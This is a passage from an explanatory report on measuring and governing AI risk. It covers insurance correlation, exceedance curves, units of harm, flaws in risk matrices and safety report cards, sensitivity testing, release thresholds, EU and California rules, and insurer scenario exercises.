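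Insurers worry that AI could cause many linked losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not a thousand or more linked claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that a premium high enough to cover the worst case would be more than customers would pay. An insurer can spread its hurricane risk by covering houses in many regions, but covering companies in many regions does not spread AI risk if they all use the same model.

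The shared cause can also be a government withdrawing a model from the market, rather than a technical fault. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Every business that had begun to rely on the model would have lost it at the same time.

Nobody can yet measure how strongly AI losses would coincide. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that no adequate record of AI catastrophes exists, and suggests learning instead from cloud outages, attacks through widely shared software and faulty model updates.

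### Equal expected harm with different worst cases

Insurers show the chance of very large losses with an exceedance curve, which gives the probability that a year's losses will reach or exceed any given amount. Kaplan and Garrick call this a risk curve.

Suppose a shopping assistant gives bad advice that costs 10,000 people about $1,000 each per year, while an AI system that helps run a power grid has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion blackout. Both systems have an expected loss of about $10 million a year.

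| Loss in one year | Shopping assistant | Grid system |
|---|---|---|
| At least $1 million | Almost certain | 0.1% |
| At least $100 million | Almost impossible | 0.1% |
| At least $10 billion | Almost impossible | 0.1% |

The two systems need different treatment. The assistant's developer can count complaints and see within months whether a fix has worked. The grid operator would have a 90% chance of seeing no blackout in ten years even if the true risk were ten times the estimate. A company that could easily pay $10 million a year in compensation might also go bankrupt after a $10 billion loss, leaving most victims with nothing.

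*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends that AI catastrophe scenarios include the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years. Both figures are useful, but each is only one point on the curve. For the grid system, both are zero because the blackout is expected less than once in 250 years. Publishing the whole curve would show the loss from the blackout too.

To build a curve from many events, actuaries often treat the year's total loss as a sum with a random number of terms:

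*X* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of events in the year and each *Z* is the loss from one event. With an average of three events a year and an average loss of $2 million per event, the expected total is $6 million. A Monte Carlo simulation gives the distribution of possible totals. The simplest version assumes that the events are independent, which would be false if one faulty update caused several of them.

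Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, begin with this model and argue that events nobody has imagined are the harder problem. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. US terrorism insurers already do part of this. In 2024 the government asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

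### Money, healthy years and harms without a price

Adding different kinds of harm requires a common unit, and choosing one involves a value judgement.

| Unit | Value judgement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Money | How many dollars a life or an illness is worth | Dignity, and unfairness that costs nobody money |
| Disability-adjusted life years | How bad each illness is compared with death | Theft, discrimination and loss of trust |
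| Severity points | How many minor harms equal one serious harm | Often, the number of people affected |
| Unmerged profile | Which harms get their own line | An overall ranking |

A disability-adjusted life year is one lost year of healthy life. Analysts multiply the years people live with an illness by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), then add the years lost through early death. If 1,000 people are depressed for six months at a weight of 0.4, and ten people each die 40 years early, the total is 200 + 400, or 600.

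Researchers can also estimate the cost of illness in money. *Comparison of methods for calculating the health costs of endocrine disrupters* describes how they use attributable fractions to do this for illness caused by chemicals. In the teenager example, if each of the 1,000 extra cases costs $5,000 in treatment and lost earnings, the harm is $5 million. This figure leaves out the suffering itself and gives less weight to people with low earnings.

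The exchange rate between units can determine which product looks worse. Suppose two chatbots cause these harms in a year:

| Harm | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost to fraud | $40 million | $10 million |
| Healthy years lost | 100 | 300 |
| People shown in fake sexual images | 500 | 0 |

If a healthy year is worth $50,000, the harm is $45 million for A and $25 million for B. If it is worth $200,000, the harm is $60 million for A and $70 million for B. The ranking reverses at $150,000. More data about the chatbots cannot show which value is right. The 500 people in the fake images do not affect either result.

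An analyst could put a price on the images, perhaps by asking people what they would pay to avoid them. But rich people would offer more than poor people, and the wrong done to each victim does not depend on income. A total in dollars can also miss discrimination. A hiring system that wrongly rejects 200 women may cost its victims the same earnings as one that wrongly rejects 100 women and 100 men, so the total would treat the two as equally harmful.

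Loss of trust may be the hardest harm to include in a total. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI-generated misinformation pollutes a shared information environment, and that the resulting harms are difficult to trace and price. Kaminski (2022), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, counts contested and unquantifiable harms among the inherent difficulties of regulating by risk. A regulator who acts only on the total treats any harm without a number as if it were zero.

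A profile that rates each kind of harm separately, such as MIT's ratings for 13 categories, avoids setting exchange rates between them. One incident can still cause several types of harm, so adding up the counts would include some incidents more than once. The choice of categories is also open to dispute, and *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) finds no clear consensus on a full list of harms or of benefits. A profile is still the better starting point, because readers can apply their own exchange rates to it but cannot recover the separate harms from a total.

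### How matrices and averages reverse a ranking

Many organisations avoid units and use a risk matrix, a grid that combines a likelihood rating with a severity rating. A risk matrix can rank a small risk above a large one.

Suppose a company has three bands for likelihood (below 1%, 1% to 10%, and above 10%) and three for damage (below $1 million, $1 million to $100 million, and above $100 million). It numbers each set of bands from 1 to 3 and scores a risk by multiplying its likelihood number by its damage number.

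| | Likelihood | Damage | Matrix score | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 1 | 9% | $90 million | 2 × 2 = 4 | $8.1 million |
| Risk 2 | 11% | $2 million | 3 × 2 = 6 | $220,000 |

The matrix ranks the second risk higher, although the first has about 37 times the expected damage.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example that uses a matrix from a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the first as a medium risk and the second as high. But the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

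The underlying problem is that these ratings, like severity levels for AI incidents, are ranks and not amounts, so even the choice of numbers for the levels can reverse a result. Suppose one AI system has caused three incidents at the middle level of a five-level severity scale, while another has caused two at the lowest level and one at the highest. If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, the totals are 9 and 7, and the first system looks worse. Krisper also lists a scale numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. With those numbers, the totals are 12 and 18, and the second system looks worse.

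Some users of these methods know about the problem. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns particle therapy for cancer, multiplies three ratings together. Its appendix acknowledges that statements such as "twice the risk" are not formally valid and that averaging across raters is not justified.

An average safety rating can hide rare but dangerous replies. For example, one chatbot might score 5 out of 7 in every conversation, while another scores 7 in 90% of conversations and 1 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 6.4 compared with 5, but only it gives dangerous replies. The share of conversations below a stated score is more informative.

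Bands with numerical limits are safer to combine than ranks. Wisakanto and colleagues combine their tenfold bands into aggregated estimates in a report card. If ten independent risks each have a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the chance that at least one occurs is between about 1% and 10%. The total is therefore one band higher than any single risk, and a report card that showed only the highest single band would understate it.

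### Safety scores and report cards

*CORTEX* (2025) combines weighted ratings of an AI vulnerability into a score between 0 and 1, then sorts the scores into five tiers. One of its examples, failure to hand a problem over from AI to a human, scores 0.543 and counts as moderate. A simulation with 1,000 random draws gives a standard deviation of only 0.015, but this reflects just the variation the researchers assumed in the ratings. The score is neither a probability nor an amount of damage, so nobody can use it to work out whether a $1 million safeguard is worth buying.

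*AI Harmonics* (2025) avoids some of this arithmetic by using an index based on the order of severity levels. This is more defensible, but the index shows which harms to prioritize, not how much harm there is.

The best-known report card rates companies rather than individual risks. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave seven experts evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms, and governance. The experts graded each company in the domains they knew, and the institute averaged each company's six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

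Small differences in such a score mean little. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud, another Chinese company, by 0.88 to 0.87, even though Alibaba Cloud's letter grade is at least as good in every domain. This is probably because the same letter can cover slightly different underlying scores.

Weighting the domains equally also affects the ranking. xAI ranks below Z.ai only because of its F for current harms. In each of the other five domains, its letter grade is equal to or better than Z.ai's. A reader who cares mostly about risk assessment and safety frameworks would therefore rank xAI above Z.ai.

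The index grades safety practices, not risk. Its indicators don't include how many people use a company's products, so a company with a C could easily do more total harm than one with an F and few customers. The institute acknowledges that its domain for current harms relies on benchmarks and documented incidents, and says this probably understates harms such as psychosis, wrongful deaths and the concentration of power.

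Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, suggest that a summary score should show how each part contributed and take account of the setting where people will use the system. The institute publishes its domain grades, which meets much of the first suggestion, but keeps each expert's grades confidential. Readers therefore can't tell whether a C means every expert gave a C or some gave an A and others an F.

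### When to subtract benefits

AI can prevent harm as well as cause it. Return to the million teenagers with a baseline risk of 5%, and suppose that another 30% use chatbots lightly, which reduces their risk of depression by a twentieth. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* gives a version of the attributable fraction for several levels of exposure. If the comparison is a world in which nobody uses chatbots, it becomes

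(Σ*p*ᵢ*RR*ᵢ − 1) / Σ*p*ᵢ*RR*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of people at each level of use and *RR*ᵢ is their relative risk. The sum is 0.66 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 1.5, or 1.005, so the net fraction is about 0.5%. Heavy use causes 1,000 cases and light use prevents 750, so the net harm is 250 cases.

The net figure of 250 cases is the right one for a government deciding whether to ban chatbots altogether, if depression is the only outcome that matters. A developer deciding whether to limit heavy use needs the separate figures instead, because a limit might prevent many of the 1,000 cases caused by heavy use and still let light use prevent 750. If light use had prevented 1,000 cases, the net harm would be zero, but 1,000 heavy users would still have become depressed.

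Anterola and colleagues' estimate of $67.9 billion in cyber harm is a gross figure, which does not subtract the harm prevented by using AI in defence. About $50 billion of it comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they judge that defensive AI is most mature. If defenders prevented 25%, 50% or 75% of that part, the total would fall to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion or $30.7 billion. The net figure is useful for predicting the world's total losses, but it is of little use for assessing the risk to a small firm with old software, which may face better-equipped attackers and gain nothing from a bank's improved defences.

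Cost-benefit analysis often approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do. This is easiest to defend when the same people receive the benefits and bear the risks, and have agreed to both, as when a patient accepts a drug's side effects. Generative AI often doesn't meet these conditions. For example, a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image does not benefit when the same software saves other people an hour a day. In most of the 499 incidents that Li and colleagues analysed, the victims had not used the system.

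## Testing the estimate and using it in a decision

Suppose a company has promised not to release a model if one kind of AI-assisted cyberattack would then cause more than $25 million of damage a year. Its analysts estimate the damage with the invented four-factor attack model from earlier. Their best guess is $13.5 million a year, but the average over all the simulations is $33 million, and the 90% range is $1.5 million to $120 million. The company has to decide how much to trust these figures and which one to compare with its threshold.

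### Finding the inputs that matter

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when an input changes. In the simplest version, the analyst moves one input to each end of its range and keeps the others at their best-guess values.

| Input | 90% range | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 60 to 240 | $6.8 million to $27 million |
| Attempts per actor | 7.5 to 30 | $6.8 million to $27 million |
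| Probability of success | 1% to 9% | $4.5 million to $41 million |
| Damage per success | $50,000 to $1.25 million | $2.7 million to $68 million |

Any one of the four inputs could push the damage over $25 million, so the company can't ignore the uncertainty in any of them. If changing the number of actors had moved the result only between $12 million and $15 million, an error in that number would hardly matter.

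An input's contribution is harder to measure when several inputs change together. In the invented example, AI raised the best guess from $4 million to $13.5 million by increasing all four factors. The rise in actors adds $0.8 million if the analyst applies it first and $2.25 million if last. A Shapley value averages an input's contribution over every possible order. By this measure, attempts and success contribute about $3.1 million each, damage per success $1.8 million and actors $1.4 million. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. If they do, the model is at least internally coherent, though it may still be wrong.

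### Comparing predictions with events

In a back-test, analysts give the model only the data that existed at some past date, then compare its predictions with what happened next. This comparison is hard to interpret when victims don't report every attack. Suppose the invented model predicts 54 successful attacks a year and police record 20. The prediction is far too high if every victim went to the police, but the true number is 60 if only a third did, and 200 if only a tenth did. Jackson and colleagues note that sources also differ widely in how much damage they report, which makes back-tests difficult even where records exist.

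Comparing modelled ransomware payments with the $813 million reported for 2024 was a rough test of this kind, but it checked only the baseline, not the estimate of how much AI adds.

Even a rough test is impossible for models of AI catastrophes. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes that analysts most want to predict have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for enough disasters to test the model would defeat its purpose. The 22 workshop participants did not settle what other standard of validation would be good enough.

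Analysts can still test parts of a model. In the invented attack, experts estimated that an attacker using AI had a 30% chance of getting into a victim's network. Researchers could give the AI to 200 people with similar skills and count how many get into a practice network. If 22% succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 28%, so the experts' figure is probably too high for people like these. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing such results with the model's estimates before adding the results to the model, since afterward they can't test it independently.

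### Rebuilding the model and recording its assumptions

A second team can build its own model of the same risk without seeing the first. If the second model's average is $90 million and the first's is $33 million, comparing them should show which assumptions account for the gap. The teams may still agree that staff training would prevent more damage than faster software updates. Jackson and colleagues think this agreement on rankings may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of either total. The agreement is weaker evidence if both teams relied on the same experts. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity when a language model estimates the risks of systems like itself.

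Weather forecasters combine several models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk models have no comparable record, so any weights would mostly reflect opinion. Showing each model's results separately is probably better than combining them.

Analysts should also record each assumption with its evidence and the events that would make it doubtful. For the invented case, part of the record might look like this:

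| Assumption | Evidence | Revise immediately if | Otherwise review within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of attempts succeed | Experts' estimates based on test scores | A trial gives a different rate | 3 months |
| Each success costs $250,000 | Victims' reports | One attack costs over $10 million | 6 months |
| Attackers can bypass the safeguards | Safety tests | Skilled testers stop succeeding | 3 months |

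Workshop participants generally preferred to update a model when the evidence changes rather than only on a fixed schedule, but they did not agree on how often to update it.

They also doubted that more detail always helps. If analysts split a poorly understood attack into 50 stages instead of four, the result may look more accurate while depending on many more guesses. Other open questions include how many scenarios are enough and which type of diagram suits which risk.

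### Thresholds in aviation, law and company policy

Aviation has one of the clearest risk thresholds. Regulators in the United States and Europe require that each type of failure that could destroy an airliner happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have each such type of failure about once every 330 years.

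Test flights alone could not establish this, because the 3/*n* rule would require 3 billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years of flying by the whole fleet. Engineers instead calculate the probability from component failure rates, as Rasmussen's team did for reactors.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk differently. Jackson and colleagues summarise the definition as a risk that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This sets a severity but no numerical probability, so one reader might consider a 1 in 1,000 chance plausible while another might require 1 in 10.

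Capability thresholds in company frameworks trigger a response such as pausing deployment or better protecting the model against theft. These thresholds are practical because developers can test for a capability before release, but the test result does not reflect how many people will have access to the model.

| Threshold | Probability | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Loss of the aircraft |
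| SB 53 | No number | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| Company capability threshold | Usually no number | Usually described in words |

Aviation's number would be hard to transfer to AI. A chatbot with 10 million relevant conversations a week would reach a billion in about two years, so a limit of one disaster per billion conversations would allow a disaster about every two years. A conversation is also a poor unit of exposure for misuse, since one attacker might need a thousand conversations and another only one.

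### When the range straddles the threshold

The company in the invented case has a $25 million threshold, but it still has to choose which part of its estimate to compare with that threshold.

| Figure used | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $13.5 million | Release |
| Average | $33 million | Hold back |
| Upper end of the 90% range | $120 million | Hold back |

The median and the average are both central estimates, but here they lead to opposite decisions. The true figure has about a 32% chance of being above $25 million, so the decision based on the median is more likely to be correct. The average also accounts for how large the damage could be if that decision is wrong, so it makes more sense for a company that will face many such decisions and cares about the total damage.

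Using the upper end is the most cautious choice, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may require it. It gives the company a reason to collect better data, because a narrower range makes approval easier, but also a reason to understate its uncertainty.

The company could instead gather more data first. Damage per success is the most uncertain input, so suppose a three-month study of victims' losses would establish it exactly.

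| Average loss found by the study | Median | Average | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $5.4 million | $8 million | $24 million |
| $250,000 | $13.5 million | $20 million | $59 million |
| $500,000 | $27 million | $40 million | $118 million |

All three rules allow the company to release the model if the study finds $100,000, and none do if it finds $500,000. If the study confirms the original guess of $250,000, the rules still give different answers, but the average now falls below the threshold. Before paying for a study, a company can therefore work out which results would change its decision.

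The rule also has to specify whether the model is on the market during the study. If it is, the average estimate implies about $8 million of damage in those three months. If the company holds it back, users go without its benefits.

### What the law requires as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act obliges companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers these risks, companies agree to:

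- write scenarios for each risk and model them with methods that are at least "state of the art"
- estimate the probability and severity of the harm
- set measurable risk tiers in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached
- apply a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable
- state which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasons for proceeding

Under the code, the estimate can be a label such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of a number. The tiers must refer to capabilities, but risk estimates are optional, so a company could follow the code without ever stating a numerical probability.

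The safety margin is more useful for quantitative work, because companies have to consider how accurate similar assessments have been. If earlier estimates by the same method were typically wrong by a factor of three, the company in the example might act at a third of its threshold, or about $8 million. Even its median estimate would then exceed that limit. Companies also have to update their reports when new evidence undermines them, and usually at least every six months for their most capable models.

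Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

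Checking the answers will be difficult. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that developers' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

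California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. But no state law sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). A separate law creates government-approved auditors, and companies can choose whether to use them. On 18 November, the state published its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026).

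### Separating the assessment of risk from its acceptance

Whether $33 million is a good estimate is mostly a question of fact, but whether a useful product justifies $25 million a year in harm is a question of values. The Red Book's committee wanted to keep these questions separate. According to the essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, when the two are combined, officials tailor assessments to the policy they want and then present the policy as if science had settled it. A product manager with a release date has a reason to prefer an estimate below $25 million.

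The EU code includes a version of this separation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the code's four roles: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. A company can comply by giving risk assessment to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The separation is only partial because that executive still works for the company.

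Workshop participants suggested a stronger division of work, in which developers build a basic risk model and outside evaluators challenge it with independent information. They thought an organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute cites research indicating that companies lack the independence to monitor themselves. Other scholars reply that only developers have enough expertise and resources to manage these risks. Both points can be true, and together they support letting developers do much of the technical work while outsiders check it.

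None of this determines who should accept the risk. In the invented case, the company chose the $25 million threshold, but the victims of the attacks would bear most of the damage. Kaminski lists, as one of the shortcomings of risk regulation, that it lacks ways for the public to take part.

### Who sets the default assumptions

The separation can't be complete, because assessors have to make assumptions wherever data are missing, and each assumption includes a judgement about how much caution is appropriate. The forever chemicals essay argues from the history of chemical and radiation regulation that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions", and that they can do so without making an openly political claim.

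One of its examples is the 2025 order to reconsider the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk. Another concerns IRIS, the programme that has produced EPA's assessments of individual chemicals for nearly 40 years. EPA's deputy administrator told the agency to stop using IRIS and have EPA's policy offices do the assessments. Chris Frey, who led EPA's research arm under President Biden, objected that decisions should not dictate the science that is meant to inform them.

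The invented cyber estimate shows how this could happen with AI. It ignores the model's safeguards. Assuming they work in 60% of cases cuts the best guess to $7.8 million. If the uncertainty shrinks in proportion, the average falls from $33 million to about $19 million, which is below the threshold. The company could then release the model without collecting any new data or changing its threshold.

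The essay's claim is too strong when there is plenty of evidence. If the company had measured how often its safeguards fail against real attackers, the default would hardly matter. Such evidence is usually scarce for new models, so someone without a stake in the release should choose the defaults and publish them before the results are known.

### False precision, delay and harms that resist counting

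A figure such as $33 million looks more certain than the guesses behind it. Reporting a range helps, but the range can be too narrow, as it was in the reactor study. A critic might reasonably prefer simply to call the risk "serious but uncertain".

Defenders of quantification reply that verbal judgments of risk hide the same assumptions. An executive who calls a release "acceptably safe" has also made assumptions about how many attackers there are and how often they succeed, but nobody can check them. Two directors may agree that an attack is "unlikely" when one means 1% and the other 20%. The reply is a good answer to the charge of false precision, provided that analysts publish their assumptions and the full range of their estimates.

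It deals less well with the problem of delay. The forever chemicals essay quotes the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who saw risk assessment as a movement towards "massive overcomplication and overabstraction". He feared that endless refinement would become a reason never to act on harms already obvious to the people suffering them. If heavy chatbot use causes 1,000 cases of depression a year, as in the earlier example, 2,000 cases will occur during a two-year study unless regulators act in the meantime.

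GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that responding too early to fast-changing technology can also entrench ineffective policies. A sensible compromise is to set a deadline for the study and decide in advance what to do if the evidence is still unclear by then.

The defenders' reply is weakest for harms that are hard to count. People who object to fake sexual images made without consent are not implicitly estimating damage. The risk communication expert Peter Sandman, also quoted in the essay, proposed defining risk as hazard plus outrage, because experts focus on the hazard and the public focuses on what makes it unacceptable. Sandman still considered quantitative assessment the best way to judge the size of a hazard, but warned that experts who use it to dismiss public concern will discredit it.

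Regulators can sometimes act without an estimate. An EU ban on AI systems that generate explicit sexual content without the subject's consent was due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to 高's article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Legislators could decide that such systems were unacceptable without knowing how many people they would harm. Kaminski also says regulators have neglected licensing, liability and rules about product design.

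### Pricing AI disasters as insurers price terrorism

Insurers may be able to supply some of the missing numbers for disasters that have never happened. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government copy its yearly exercise in which terrorism insurers estimate their losses from an invented attack. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software.

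Insurers estimate their total losses and how much of those losses they and the government would each have to cover. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. The programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI disaster could be global and could set off others, which would make it much harder to estimate than a single terrorist attack. But they argue that insurance against terrorism also seemed hopeless in 2001. Many AI disasters would also cause damage that insurers already know how to price, such as lost business and medical costs.

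However, the exercise mainly estimates how much a scenario would cost, not how likely it is. Suppose insurers put the loss from an AI-assisted attack on hospitals at $50 billion. The expected annual loss is $50 million if the attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, and $1 billion if the chance is 1 in 50. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* therefore recommends a national database of AI incidents to supply the missing data on how often losses occur and how large they are.

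The 2026 scenario includes a default assumption that cloud services return within a week, and a longer outage could cost far more.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds as another way to price such risks. Investors in these bonds receive regular payments but can lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. Each AI developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge based on an independent assessment of its safety practices, so safer developers would pay less. Pricing the bonds would still require estimates of the probabilities.

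An AI version of the terrorism exercise would also need different questions. Many insurers must offer terrorism cover, so their losses partly reflect the damage to society. But insurers that exclude AI from their policies, as some are trying to do, could accurately report almost no losses from an AI catastrophe.
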